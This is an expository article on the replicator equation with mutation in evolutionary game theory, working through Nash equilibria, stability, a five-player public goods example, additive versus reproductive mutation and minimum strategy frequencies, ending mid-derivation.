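# Replicator dynamics with mutation in games with several strategies

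## The replicator equation and the public goods game without mutation

Evolutionary game theory studies how types of behaviour spread in a large population when the success of each type depends on how common the others are. Biologists developed it in the 1970s to explain animal conflict, and economists later used it to model people who learn from and imitate one another. Its basic tool is the replicator equation, a differential equation under which a strategy becomes more common when it earns more than the population's average and rarer when it earns less. Replicator dynamics with mutation adds a term for individuals who change strategy at random. Mutation makes the biggest difference where a strategy is completely absent, because under the equation without mutation that strategy stays absent even if it would earn more than the average.

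Taylor and Jonker (1978) introduced the replicator equation in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*. Schuster and Sigmund named it five years later, as Chen, Yi and Ma (2026) recount in *A general classification of the replication dynamics with a unique fixed point*.

### Population states and the equation

Each individual uses one of n strategies, and x_i is the fraction of the population that uses strategy i. The list x = (x_1, ..., x_n) is the population state. Its entries are non-negative and sum to one, so the possible states form a simplex, which is a line segment for two strategies, a triangle for three, and a tetrahedron for four. At each corner, the whole population uses a single strategy. In the interior every strategy is present, and on the boundary at least one is absent. A face is the part of the boundary where some particular strategies are absent. The faces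 of the triangle are its edges and corners.

Let f_i(x) be the average payoff of an individual who uses strategy i when the population is in state x, and let f̄(x) = x_1 f_1(x) + ... + x_n f_n(x) be the average payoff of everyone. The replicator equation is

dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄), for i = 1, ..., n.

The left side is the rate at which the frequency of strategy i changes. Dividing both sides by x_i gives the growth rate per user, which is the strategy's payoff minus the average payoff. The right sides add up to f̄ − f̄ = 0 over all strategies, so the frequencies always sum to one.

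Taylor and Jonker derived the equation from births and deaths. Let n_i be the number of individuals who use strategy i and N the size of the population, and suppose that payoff is a growth rate, so that dn_i/dt = f_i n_i. The whole population grows at the rate f̄. Since x_i = n_i/N, the quotient rule gives dx_i/dt = f_i x_i − f̄ x_i, which is the replicator equation.

Imitation also leads to the replicator equation. Suppose that individuals occasionally look at a randomly chosen other and copy that person's strategy only if it earns more, with a probability proportional to the gain. Users of strategies i and j meet in proportion to x_i x_j, so the net flow from j to i is x_i x_j (f_i − f_j), whichever of the two earns more. Summing over j gives x_i (f_i − f̄) again. The same equation therefore applies whether the population consists of organisms that breed or people who copy.

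The derivation from births assumes that individuals differ in their growth only through the game. Tarnita and Traulsen (2025), in *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or “When not to think cooperation”*, show that if two types grow at different rates even in isolation, and the population cannot grow without bound, then the frequencies no longer follow an equation of their own, because their changes also depend on the total population size. A type that loses the game can then persist by breeding faster. The assumption limits the systems to which the equation applies, but it does not undermine the mathematics that follows, which takes it as given.

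### Why an absent strategy stays absent

The factor x_i in front of the bracket does a great deal of work. If x_i = 0, then dx_i/dt = 0 however large f_i might be. Solving the equation for one strategy along a given path makes this explicit:

x_i(t) = x_i(0) · exp( ∫ (f_i − f̄) ds ), with the integral running from 0 to t.

The exponential is always positive and finite, so a frequency that starts at zero stays at zero, and one that starts above zero may approach zero but never reaches it in finite time. Each face of the simplex is therefore invariant, as is the interior, meaning that a population that starts there stays there.

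At a corner only one strategy is present, so its payoff is the average payoff and the bracket is zero. Every corner is therefore a rest point, a population state at which no frequency changes. This holds even at a corner where any newcomer would earn far more than the residents and take over, because there is no newcomer to copy.

That is a feature of copying or inheritance, not of games in general. Sandholm (2007), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, compares the replicator equation with rules under which individuals can examine strategies nobody currently uses. Under one of these rules, the Smith dynamic, individuals pick a strategy at random from the full list and switch to it with a probability proportional to the gain. Its rest points are exactly the Nash equilibria of the game. These are also rest points of the replicator equation, which usually has others as well.

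### Which rest points are Nash equilibria, and which of those are stable

A Nash equilibrium is a population state z at which no strategy, present or absent, would earn more than the average, so f_i(z) ≤ f̄(z) for every i. The strategies present must then all earn exactly the average, because if one earned less, another would have to earn more. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore a rest point. A rest point only requires that all strategies present earn the same, so it is a Nash equilibrium if and only if no absent strategy would earn more. Every interior rest point meets this condition because no strategy is absent. A rest point z on the boundary meets it if f_i(z) − f̄(z), the rate at which a tiny group playing i would grow, is not positive for any absent strategy i.

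A Nash equilibrium is strict if only one strategy is present and every absent strategy would earn less than it.

Stability concerns what happens after a small disturbance. A rest point is stable if every solution that starts close enough to it stays close, and asymptotically stable if such solutions also converge to it. Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, collect the links with Nash equilibrium under the name "folk theorem of evolutionary game theory":

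- Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point.
- Every strict Nash equilibrium is asymptotically stable.
- If a solution starts in the interior and converges to a rest point, that rest point is a Nash equilibrium.
- Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium.

The theorem also covers games played in groups, where payoffs need not be linear in the frequencies. At a strict equilibrium, each absent strategy earns less than the average by some margin ε. By continuity, a margin of ε/2 remains nearby, so these strategies die out at least as fast as e^(−εt/2) if introduced in small numbers. Sigmund (2011) gives an argument in *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory* that proves the theorem's last two statements. If z is not a Nash equilibrium, some strategy earns more than the average by a positive margin everywhere near z. Its frequency grows exponentially while the state remains near z, but it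 cannot exceed 1, so the state must eventually leave.

None of the four statements holds in reverse. Consider a two-strategy coordination game in which players receive a payoff of 1 if they match and −1 if they do not. With two strategies, the replicator equation reduces to dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_1 − f_2), where x is the frequency of strategy 1, and here f_1 − f_2 = 4x − 2. The even mix x = 1/2 is a Nash equilibrium, but it is unstable because any majority, however small, grows toward the whole population. A stable equilibrium also need not be strict. In the Hawk-Dove game, animals compete for a prize worth G, and an injury reduces an animal's payoff by C > G. When a fraction x of the population fights, the payoff advantage of fighting is (G − Cx)/2. The fraction that fights therefore increases below x = G/C and decreases above it, so this mixed state is asymptotically stable although it is not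 strict.

With more strategies, comparing payoffs at a mixed state does not determine whether it is stable, so one has to linearise. Let u be a small displacement from the rest point, with entries that sum to zero so that the state remains in the simplex. To first order, du/dt = Ju, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives of the right-hand sides. If every eigenvalue of J for such displacements has a negative real part, the rest point is asymptotically stable; if one has a positive real part, it is unstable. A regular equilibrium is a rest point for which J, restricted to these displacements, is invertible, which means that the first-order motion does not vanish in any direction. Regularity does not imply stability, since the even mix in the coordination game is regular but unstable.

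Regularity can fail in simple games. Suppose strategy 1 earns 1 against itself and every other pairing earns 0. Then f_1 = x and f_2 = 0, and the equation is dx/dt = x²(1 − x). The state x = 0 is a Nash equilibrium, because a lone user of strategy 1 would earn the same as everyone else. It is also unstable, and the derivative of the right-hand side, 2x − 3x², is zero there. Equilibria like this one, where an absent strategy would earn as much as the strategies in use, cause most of the difficulties when mutation is added.

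Taylor and Jonker's example shows that a Nash equilibrium need not be stable under the replicator equation. Strategy 1 earns 2, 1 and 5 against strategies 1, 2 and 3; strategy 2 earns 5, α and 0; strategy 3 earns 1, 4 and 3. For every α between −8 and 8.5, the game has one interior Nash equilibrium, which is asymptotically stable when α is below 3 and unstable when it is above 3. Evolutionary stability, the most common static test in biology, requires that any small group that switches to another mix of strategies earn less on average than the rest. The equilibrium passes this test only when α is below 0, so between 0 and 3 it is asymptotically stable but not evolutionarily stable. Taylor and Jonker also inferred that a stable isolated cycle appears just above 3, but a later theorem that Hofbauer and Sigmund report proves this wrong, since the replicator equation with three strategies and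 pairwise payoffs has no isolated periodic orbits.

### The linear public goods game

In the linear public goods game, groups of d players form at random. Each cooperator pays a cost c into a common pot, and each defector pays nothing. The pot grows by a factor r, and the group then divides it equally among all d members, whether they paid or not. Consider a player with k cooperators among the d − 1 others. Balabanova, Duong and Han (2025), in *Replicator-mutator dynamics for public goods games with institutional incentives*, write the two possible payoffs as

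- rc(k + 1)/d − c for a cooperator,
- rck/d for a defector.

Subtracting the first from the second removes k, and what remains is c − rc/d. The difference is the same in every group, so averaging over random groups leaves it alone:

f_D − f_C = c(1 − r/d).

A contributor pays c and gets back only rc/d, a share of the enlarged contribution. The usual condition 1 < r < d makes this a dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, because rc/d is less than c when r < d. But a population of defectors earns nothing, while each member of a population of cooperators earns (r − 1)c, which is positive because r > 1.

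This gap in average payoffs differs from the gap within a single group, where a defector always earns c more than a cooperator because both receive the same share and only the cooperator contributes. Hauert (2005), in *Public goods games*, points out that this remains true when r exceeds d, yet cooperation then takes over the population. Selection acts on payoffs averaged over all groups, and on average a cooperator's group has one more contributor than a defector's, the cooperator itself. A defector's average payoff therefore exceeds a cooperator's by c(1 − r/d), which is negative when r exceeds d.

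With x now the frequency of cooperators, the replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = −c(1 − r/d) x(1 − x).

The gap is a nonzero constant, so the only rest points are the two corners, full defection at x = 0 and full cooperation at x = 1. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection*, start from the same constant gap and add a risk of collective loss that rises with the number of defectors in the group. The gap then depends on the population state, and full cooperation and full defection can both be stable. Punishment and institutional incentives also change the gap.

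### A worked case: five players, r = 3, c = 1

Take d = 5, r = 3 and c = 1. A contribution of 1 grows to 3 and returns 0.6 to each of the five players, so the contributor loses 0.4 on balance. A player meets 4x cooperators on average among the four others, which gives f_D = 2.4x and f_C = 2.4x − 0.4. The average payoff is f̄ = 2x, and the equation is

dx/dt = −0.4 x(1 − x).

At full defection everyone earns 0 and a single cooperator would earn −0.4. Full defection is therefore a strict Nash equilibrium and asymptotically stable. At full cooperation everyone earns 2, but a single defector would earn 2.4, so full cooperation is a rest point and not a Nash equilibrium, and it is unstable. The derivative of the right-hand side is −0.4(1 − 2x), which equals −0.4 at full defection and +0.4 at full cooperation. Both rest points are regular. (Balabanova and colleagues print the slope at full defection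 as r − d, which would be −2 here; the factor c/d is missing. The sign is right and so is their conclusion about stability, but the size will matter when mutation has to compete with selection.)

The equation has an explicit solution, in which the ratio of cooperators to defectors, x/(1 − x), shrinks by the factor e^(−0.4t) after time t. A population with 99% cooperators falls to one half after about 11.5 units of time and to 1% after about 23. Starting from 99.99%, the fall to one half alone takes about 23 units. This time grows without limit as the initial share of cooperators approaches 100%, and a population of only cooperators never changes. Defectors always earn more than cooperators, but as they spread, the average payoff falls from nearly 2 toward 0.

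### Three questions for the equation with mutation

Full cooperation persists in this example only because the number of defectors is exactly zero. If a few individuals switch strategy at random, regardless of payoffs, some cooperators become defectors, the defectors spread, and full cooperation is no longer a rest point. Full defection is not a rest point either, because random switching keeps producing a few cooperators, even though they earn less than the average.

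Does every strategy then persist, or can selection still push one arbitrarily close to extinction? If the corners are no longer rest points, where are the rest points, and is there one near each of the old ones? As the mutation rate tends to zero, do the rest points converge to all the rest points of the equation without mutation, or only to some of them? The worked case has two candidates for the limit, and a single defector can be enough for the population to leave one of them.

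## Choosing how mutation enters the equation

Modellers add mutation to the replicator equation in two main ways. Under additive mutation, individuals switch strategy at random, whatever they earn. Under reproductive mutation, strategies change only through copying errors during reproduction, so a strategy that earns more also produces more mutants. The choice affects where the population settles. It also determines whether adding the same amount to everyone's payoff changes the dynamics, which it never does without mutation.

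### Additive and reproductive mutation

Suppose that each individual gives up its strategy at rate M and draws a new one, which is strategy i with probability c_i. Strategy i then gains users at rate M c_i and loses them at rate M x_i, so the equation becomes

dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄) + M(c_i − x_i).

(The c_i are probabilities that sum to one and have nothing to do with the cost c of a contribution.) The new term pulls the population toward the mix (c_1, ..., c_n), and it pulls harder the further away the population is. Mutation is uniform if every strategy is an equally likely target, so that c_i = 1/n. With μ = M/n, the equation is then

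dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄) + μ(1 − n x_i).

For reproductive mutation, let q_ji be the probability that the offspring of a parent with strategy j uses strategy i. Users of strategy j produce offspring at rate x_j f_j, and the equation is

dx_i/dt = Σ_j x_j f_j q_ji − x_i f̄.

If every offspring copies its parent correctly, this form reduces to the replicator equation. But f_j must now be a birth rate, so it cannot be negative. In the five-player public goods game with r = 3 and c = 1, a lone cooperator among defectors earns −0.4. The replicator equation can handle this payoff because it depends only on payoff differences, but the reproductive form would give the cooperator a negative birth rate, and so a negative rate of producing mutants.

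The additive form suits adults who explore new strategies. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulates such adults in repeated two-person games. When individuals can revise their strategy, they adopt a random one with a small probability, and otherwise may copy a random role model. The reproductive form suits organisms that inherit their behaviour. Salahshour and Couzin (2025), in *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas*, model two-person games in which offspring inherit a degree of altruism between 0 and 1, except for a small fraction that draw a new value at random from the whole range.

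Both processes can operate at once. Balabanova and colleagues add the term μ(1 − n x_i) to the reproductive form and study public goods games under the combined equation. They note that earlier work on public goods games with institutional incentives used only additive mutation, in one case to represent errors in people's decisions.

### The equation's origins in genetics

Both forms come from population genetics, where the competing types are variants of a gene, called alleles. In the reproductive equation that K. P. Hadeler studied in 1981, selection determines how many copies of each allele survive, and mutation then alters some of them. James Crow and Motoo Kimura, and later Ethan Akin, had used an equation with separate terms for selection and mutation. They reasoned that in a short time Δt each process changes the frequencies by an amount proportional to Δt, while their interaction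 has an effect proportional to (Δt)², which is negligible.

Hofbauer (1985), in *The Selection Mutation Equation*, connected the two equations by multiplying both the fitness differences and the mutation rates in Hadeler's equation by a small number δ, and speeding up time by a factor of 1/δ to compensate. As δ goes to zero, Hadeler's equation turns into the one with separate terms. Hofbauer did not try to settle which equation was correct, since they agree when selection and mutation are both weak.

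The same paper gives a mathematical reason to prefer mutation rates that depend only on the target, as in M(c_i − x_i). With such rates, every solution approaches the set of rest points, while other rates allow stable cycles. This result assumes that each pair of alleles has a single fitness, which corresponds to a game in which both players always receive the same payoff, so it does not cover games in which one player gains at another's expense.

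Page and Nowak (2002), in *Unifying Evolutionary Dynamics*, showed that the reproductive form is equivalent to the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. The reproductive form reduces to the replicator equation if there are no copying errors, and to the quasispecies equation of molecular evolution if each type has a constant birth rate. Duong and Han (2019), in *On equilibrium properties of the replicator-mutator equation in deterministic and random games*, list further uses, including chemical reaction networks and the evolution of language. In the language models, q_ji is the probability that a child who learns from a speaker of grammar j acquires grammar i.

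### Deriving the additive form from the reproductive form

In *The Stabilisation of Equilibria in Evolutionary Game Dynamics through Mutation*, Bauer, Broom and Alonso (2019) derive the additive form for games with several interacting populations. The steps are the same for a single population.

Begin by separating how often copying errors occur from where they lead. For j ≠ i, write q_ji = ε m_ji, where ε measures the overall strength of mutation and the numbers m_ji its relative frequency in each direction. An offspring of strategy i is a correct copy with the remaining probability, 1 − ε Σ_(k≠i) m_ik. Substituting this into the reproductive form gives

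dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄) + ε Σ_(j≠i) (m_ji x_j f_j − m_ij x_i f_i).

The selection term is now the familiar one. The mutation term counts the mutants that arrive from other strategies, minus those that leave.

Next, give every individual an additional birth rate B, which stands for all the reproduction that does not depend on the game. This leaves f_i − f̄ unchanged, because B raises both by the same amount. The mutation term does change, and the equation becomes

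dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄) + ε Σ_(j≠i) (m_ji x_j f_j − m_ij x_i f_i) + εB Σ_(j≠i) (m_ji x_j − m_ij x_i).

If B grows without bound and ε shrinks toward zero so that εB approaches a constant M, the first sum, which contains payoffs, disappears. The last sum becomes M Σ_(j≠i) (m_ji x_j − m_ij x_i), which does not depend on payoffs.

The last step is to assume that mutation rates depend only on the target strategy, so that m_ji = c_i for every j ≠ i, and that the c_i sum to one. The sum is then c_i(1 − x_i) − x_i(1 − c_i) = c_i − x_i, which gives the additive form with the term M(c_i − x_i).

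The derivation requires both selection and mutation to be weak. When B is large, the game accounts for a small part of reproduction, so selection is weak and many births occur before it changes the frequencies noticeably. Both effects remain in the equation only if ε shrinks in proportion to 1/B. If ε stayed fixed, mutants from all these births would overwhelm selection, and if it shrank faster, mutation would vanish from the equation. To support the assumption of weak selection, Bauer and colleagues cite evidence from fruit flies that most mutations that alter a protein are harmful and the others have small effects. Weak selection is therefore plausible for variants that persist side by side, but not for mutations in general.

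### Adding a constant to payoffs, and multiplying them

The five-player public goods game shows how much the background birth rate can matter. With x the frequency of cooperators, defectors earn 2.4x + B and cooperators earn 2.4x − 0.4 + B. Let a fraction q of each strategy's offspring switch to the other. Cooperators then gain q(1 − x)(2.4x + B) from defectors' offspring and lose qx(2.4x − 0.4 + B) of their own, so that

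dx/dt = −0.4x(1 − x) + q(2.8x − 4.8x²) + qB(1 − 2x).

The additive form for the same game is dx/dt = −0.4x(1 − x) + μ(1 − 2x). If μ = qB, the two equations differ only by the middle term. Setting each right-hand side to zero and solving the quadratic gives the share of cooperators at the stable rest point:

| Background B | Error probability q | μ = qB | Cooperators, reproductive form | Cooperators, additive form |
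|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 19.9% | 19.1% |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 19.2% | 19.1% |

In the first three rows, the copying error stays at 1% and the game doesn't change, but the share of cooperators rises from zero to a fifth. A higher background rate B means more births and therefore more errors, while the advantage of defecting remains 0.4. When B = 0, a population of defectors has no offspring and therefore no mutants. The last two rows illustrate the derivation by holding qB at 0.1 and increasing B tenfold, which brings the reproductive form close to the additive one.

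Adding a constant to all payoffs has no effect under the additive form, because the constant cancels in f_i − f̄ and the mutation term contains no payoffs. The additive column changes from row to row only because μ changes.

Adding a constant to all payoffs has an effect under reproductive mutation because birth rates are proportional to payoff. Other models with copying errors avoid this effect. In the public goods model of *The evolution of punishing institutions* (Salahshour, 2020), individuals become parents with a probability proportional to the exponential of their payoff. Adding a constant multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the normalization. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation* (Bladon, Galla and McKane, 2010) studies several rules for who replaces whom. Under the Moran process, where individuals reproduce in proportion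 to their fitness, a very large population follows the reproductive form, apart from a speed that varies with average fitness. A linear version of that process, where reproduction depends only on fitness differences, leads to the ordinary replicator equation when there is no mutation, but with mutation it does not lead to the reproductive form.

Multiplying payoffs has the opposite effect. If every payoff increases by a factor k, the whole right-hand side of the reproductive form does too, so the population follows the same path k times as fast. The additive form becomes

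dx_i/dt = k [ x_i (f_i − f̄) + (μ/k)(1 − n x_i) ].

Apart from the speed, this is the original game with a mutation rate k times smaller. The size of μ therefore matters only relative to the payoff differences in the game. In the worked case, defectors earn 0.4 more than cooperators, and μ = 0.01 is a fortieth of that difference. If r rises from 3 to 4.9, the difference falls to 0.02, and the same μ is half of it. An error in the payoff difference has the same effect as an error in the mutation rate, so using r − d = −2 instead of −0.4 would make mutation seem five times weaker than it is.

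### Conventions for the mutation rate

Papers also differ in what they count as one mutation. For uniform mutation among n strategies, the conventions compare as follows:

| Quantity | Change to one particular other strategy | Change to any other strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Rate μ, additive form | μ | (n − 1)μ |
| Rate M = nμ, additive form | M/n | M(n − 1)/n |
| Probability u in Bladon and colleagues | u | (n − 1)u |
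| Probability q in Duong and Han | q/(n − 1) | q |

M is larger than the rate at which individuals change strategy, because a random draw sometimes returns the strategy the individual already had. With four strategies and μ = 0.01, individuals draw at rate 0.04 and change at rate 0.03. Nowak's μ is the probability of a random draw, so it corresponds to M, not to the μ of the additive form.

The probabilities in the last two rows have natural upper limits, 1/n for u and 1 − 1/n for q. At either limit, an offspring's strategy does not depend on its parent's, and the reproductive form reduces to dx_i/dt = f̄(1/n − x_i). Duong and Han point out that the uniform mix is then a rest point whatever the game.

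Converting a mutation probability per birth, u, into a rate, μ, also requires the strength of selection. Bladon and colleagues set fitness equal to 1 − w + wπ, where π is the payoff from the game and w is the strength of selection, meaning how much the game affects fitness. Dividing the equation by w gives the payoffs their usual scale and leaves a background birth rate of (1 − w)/w. The additive form that approximates this model when w is small therefore has μ = u(1 − w)/w. For example, an error probability of u = 0.001 with w = 0.01 gives μ ≈ 0.1, about 100 times u.

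### When uniform mutation is reasonable

Uniform mutation is most plausible when there are few strategies and each is equally close to all the others. Bauer and colleagues give the example of a single position in DNA, which can hold any of four nucleotides, but warn that spontaneous switching within a fixed set does not describe every kind of biological mutation. Among people, uniform mutation fits someone who occasionally tries an option at random, without regard to current habits.

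*Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity* (Dubey and Chakraborty, 2026) applies the term μ(1 − 3x_i) to a helping game with three types: people who help because others have helped them, people who help those with a good reputation, and defectors. With this term, a defector is equally likely to mutate into either type of helper. This assumption is convenient, but nothing in the game supports or contradicts it.

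The effect of uniform mutation also depends on how the modeller divides behaviour into strategies. If the only strategies are cooperation and defection, mutation by itself leads to a population in which half are cooperators. Splitting cooperators into those who punish and those who do not raises this share to two thirds, only because two of the three strategies are now cooperative.

Unequal targets can correct for this, but Nowak uses them to favour extreme strategies, which include the most successful ones. A strategy in that model is a list of probabilities of cooperating after each possible history of play. A mutation sets each probability to its minimum with chance 1/3, to its maximum with chance 1/3, and otherwise to a random value in between. These draws do not depend on the individual's previous strategy, so the mutation term is still M(c_i − x_i), with unequal c_i. García and Traulsen,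 whose work Nowak reviews, object to uniform mutation on the more basic ground that some strategies arise more easily than others from a given starting strategy.

Mutation that favours one strategy can change which strategy is in the majority. *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games* (2026) examines games in which a player's gain from switching strategies does not depend on what others do, as in the linear public goods game. If mutation is equally likely in both directions, a player cooperates more than half the time exactly when cooperation gives the higher payoff. If mutation favours cooperation strongly enough, the player can cooperate more than half the time even when defection gives the higher payoff.

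The additive form has the same property. In the worked case, at an even mix of cooperators and defectors,

dx/dt = −0.1 + M(c_C − 1/2),

where c_C is the probability that a mutant cooperates. Uniform mutation makes the last term zero, so cooperators always end up in the minority, however high the mutation rate. If 90% of mutants cooperate, any M above 0.25 gives them a majority. A model with biased mutation can therefore produce widespread cooperation that owes nothing to the game, and it is worth checking for such a bias before crediting an institution with the result.

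In some public goods models, the mutation rate drops out. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) considers a finite population in the limit of very rare mutation. Such a population spends almost all its time with everyone cooperating or everyone defecting. The paper defends the limit as realistic for genes, which mutate slowly compared with selection and random drift. People may experiment with their behaviour much more often.

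### Traits that mutate independently

Many strategies in public goods games combine several decisions. In Salahshour's 2020 model of punishment, individuals decide whether to contribute to the public good and whether to pay into a punishment fund. Cooperators' payments go toward punishing defectors and cooperators who do not pay, while defectors have their own corresponding fund. The four strategies are therefore cooperation and defection, each with or without punishment.

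Each decision mutates separately with probability ν. An offspring inherits both decisions unchanged with probability (1 − ν)², changes only one particular decision with probability ν(1 − ν), and changes both with probability ν². For ν = 0.001, the value in the main simulations, a given single change has a probability of about one in a thousand and a double change one in a million. Uniform mutation with the same total probability of change would assign about 0.00067 to each of the three other strategies, making double changes more than 600 times as frequent as in the model and each single change a third less frequent.

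The difference matters most for a strategy that is two changes away from the most common one. Suppose that nearly everyone is a non-punishing defector, that each decision flips at rate ν = 0.001, and that cooperating without punishing and punishing without cooperating each have a payoff 0.5 below that of plain defection. Mutation and selection balance when each of these intermediate types has a frequency of about 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. Punishing cooperators then arise from the two intermediate types at a combined rate of 0.001 × (0.002 + 0.002), or four per million individuals per unit of time. Under uniform mutation with μ = 0.001, they would arise directly from defectors at a rate of about one per thousand, 250 times as often.

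Without selection, both kinds of mutation lead to the same uniform mix of the four strategies. But in M(c_i − x_i), every other strategy mutates to punishing cooperation at the same rate, whereas with independent traits the rate depends on how many decisions have to change, so no choice of the probabilities c_i can reproduce independent traits.

Recent models include more traits. *Perceptual Rationality* (Salahshour, 2025) presents a public goods model in which individuals carry one trait for how costly they believe a contribution is and another for how beneficial they believe it is. An extended version adds a third trait for how far they adopt their group's views. If each of the three traits had two values, there would be eight strategies, and changing one trait of any strategy could produce only three of the other seven.

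## Showing that every strategy stays present

Under the replicator equation, a population that starts with every strategy present keeps all of them, but the frequency of a poor strategy can approach zero. Additive uniform mutation prevents this, because any strategy becomes more common when its frequency is below a threshold that depends on the payoffs and the mutation rate. It also introduces absent strategies at once. Reproductive mutation and one-way mutation do not always have these effects, and reproductive mutation can even produce negative frequencies when payoffs are negative.

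### Why the flow points inward

The equation with additive uniform mutation is

dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄) + μ(1 − n x_i).

If strategy i is absent, then x_i = 0 and the selection term is zero, so dx_i/dt = μ. This is positive whatever payoff strategy i would earn and whatever the mix of other strategies. At a corner, where n − 1 strategies are absent, each of them starts to grow at rate μ.

It follows that no solution can leave the simplex. Suppose that a frequency x_i starts above zero and later reaches zero for the first time. Its rate of change at that moment cannot be positive, because x_i was above zero until then. But the equation gives a rate of μ, which is positive, so x_i can never reach zero. The right-hand sides also sum to zero over all strategies, since the selection terms cancel and the mutation terms sum to μ(n − n). The frequencies therefore stay positive and keep summing to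 one.

Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (*Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, 2023) reach the same conclusion geometrically, by calculating the component of the flow perpendicular to each face. They also show that additive mutation at unequal rates never carries a population out of the simplex.

An inward flow also guarantees a rest point in the interior. The proof uses Brouwer's fixed point theorem, by which every continuous map from a simplex to itself leaves at least one point where it was. Write F_i(x) for the right-hand side of the equation, and consider the map that moves each state a short step h along the flow, from x_i to x_i + hF_i(x). The new frequency is

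x_i [1 − h(f̄ + nμ − f_i)] + hμ.

Payoffs are bounded on the simplex, so for small enough h the square bracket is never negative, and each new frequency is at least hμ. The new frequencies also sum to one, so the map sends the simplex into itself and has a fixed point by Brouwer's theorem. At that point hF_i(x) = 0 for every i, so it is a rest point of the dynamics. It cannot lie on the boundary, because an absent strategy would be growing at rate μ.

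To prove that there is a rest point in the interior, one has to show that new individuals flow into absent strategies. The simplex is compact (closed and bounded) and solutions stay in it, but these two facts only guarantee a rest point somewhere in the simplex. The replicator equation has both properties, yet in the linear public goods game its only rest points are the two corners. *Dynamics of Small Autocatalytic Reaction Network II*, a work on molecules that help one another to replicate, derives an interior rest point from these two facts alone.

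Bauer and colleagues prove that an interior rest point exists for several interacting populations and for unequal mutation targets. When the mutation term is M(c_i − x_i), an absent strategy grows at rate Mc_i, so the argument works as long as every strategy is a possible mutation target.

Brouwer's theorem does not show how many rest points there are or whether the population approaches one. In rock-paper-scissors, for instance, the population can cycle around an interior rest point forever.

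### A minimum frequency for each strategy

How rare can a strategy become? Let K be a number that the strategy's shortfall, f̄ − f_i, never exceeds at any population state. The difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game always works, though a smaller K gives a better result. Replacing f_i − f̄ by its worst value, −K, gives

dx_i/dt ≥ μ − (K + nμ) x_i.

The right side is positive whenever x_i is below

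μ/(K + nμ),

so the frequency rises whenever it is below this floor. A strategy that starts above the floor can never cross it. If it starts from zero, its frequency after time t is at least the floor multiplied by 1 − e^(−(K + nμ)t).

In the five-player public goods game with r = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator earns 0.4 less than a defector. A cooperator's payoff is therefore below the average by 0.4(1 − x), where x is the frequency of cooperators, and this shortfall is at most 0.4. With n = 2 and μ = 0.01, the floor on x is 0.01/(0.4 + 0.02) = 0.0238. If the population starts with only defectors, x reaches at least half of this value within 1.7 units of time. The stable rest point is 0.0244, which is close to the floor because cooperators are rare there and their actual shortfall is almost equal to the worst case. At μ = 0.1 the gap is wider, with the floor at 0.167 and the rest point at 0.191.

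Defectors never earn less than the average, so for them K = 0 and the floor is μ/(2μ) = 1/2. The frequency of defectors increases whenever it is below one half, however small the mutation rate. Without mutation, a population of only cooperators would stay that way forever. But solving the equation from that state with μ = 0.01 shows that defectors make up half the population after about 9.3 units of time.

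The floor applies along the whole path of the population, not only at rest points, so it also limits how rare a strategy can become during a cycle. If the payoff in rock-paper-scissors is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the average payoff is always zero and no strategy's payoff can fall below −1. With K = 1 and μ = 0.01, the floor is 0.01/1.03, or just under 1%.

For a fixed mutation rate, then, selection cannot push any strategy arbitrarily close to extinction. When K is positive, the floor shrinks roughly in proportion to μ, and it is lower for strategies that can do very badly. With four strategies, μ = 0.01 and a possible shortfall of 10, the floor is only about 0.1%.

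### Mutation as a payoff bonus

Mutation brings in new users of each strategy at the same rate, μ, whether the strategy is common or rare. Relative to the number of existing users, this inflow is therefore much larger for a rare strategy. Taking x_i out of the whole right-hand side makes the effect visible:

dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i + μ/x_i − f̄ − nμ).

Now define an adjusted payoff g_i = f_i + μ/x_i. Its population average is the sum of x_i f_i + μ over all strategies, which is f̄ + nμ. The equation is therefore

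dx_i/dt = x_i (g_i − ḡ),

which is the ordinary replicator equation for a game in which every user of strategy i receives a bonus of μ/x_i. The bonus grows without bound as the strategy becomes rare, so it eventually outweighs any disadvantage in payoff. It is only a way of rewriting the equation, and nobody in the population earns more because of it.

The table below lists the bonuses in the worked public goods game with μ = 0.01. The last column includes the 0.4 by which cooperators earn less than defectors in the game itself.

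| Cooperators | Bonus to a cooperator | Bonus to a defector | Cooperators' adjusted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.40 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.011 | −0.31 |
| 2.44% | 0.41 | 0.010 | 0.00 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.010 | +0.59 |
| 0.1% | 10.00 | 0.010 | +9.59 |

At an even mix the bonuses cancel, and cooperators decline as they would without mutation. The rest point is at 2.44% cooperators, where the difference between the bonuses equals the payoff lost by cooperating. Below that share, cooperators have the higher adjusted payoff.

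Abe, Sakamoto and Iwasaki (2022), in *Mutation-Driven Follow the Regularized Leader for Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Games*, use the same identity to design a learning algorithm in which two players with opposed interests repeatedly adjust how often they choose each action. The algorithm adds (M/x_i)(c_i − x_i) to the payoff of action i, where x_i is now the probability of choosing it. If all c_i are equal, this term is μ/x_i − nμ. For the version that weights actions by the exponential of their accumulated payoff, they prove that the players' probabilities in continuous time follow the replicator equation with additive mutation exactly. Without the added term, the players' strategies can circle an equilibrium instead of approaching it.

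The bonus form also gives a formula for rest points. Every strategy is present at a rest point, so all adjusted payoffs must equal their average, and f_i + μ/x_i = f̄ + nμ. Solving for the frequency gives

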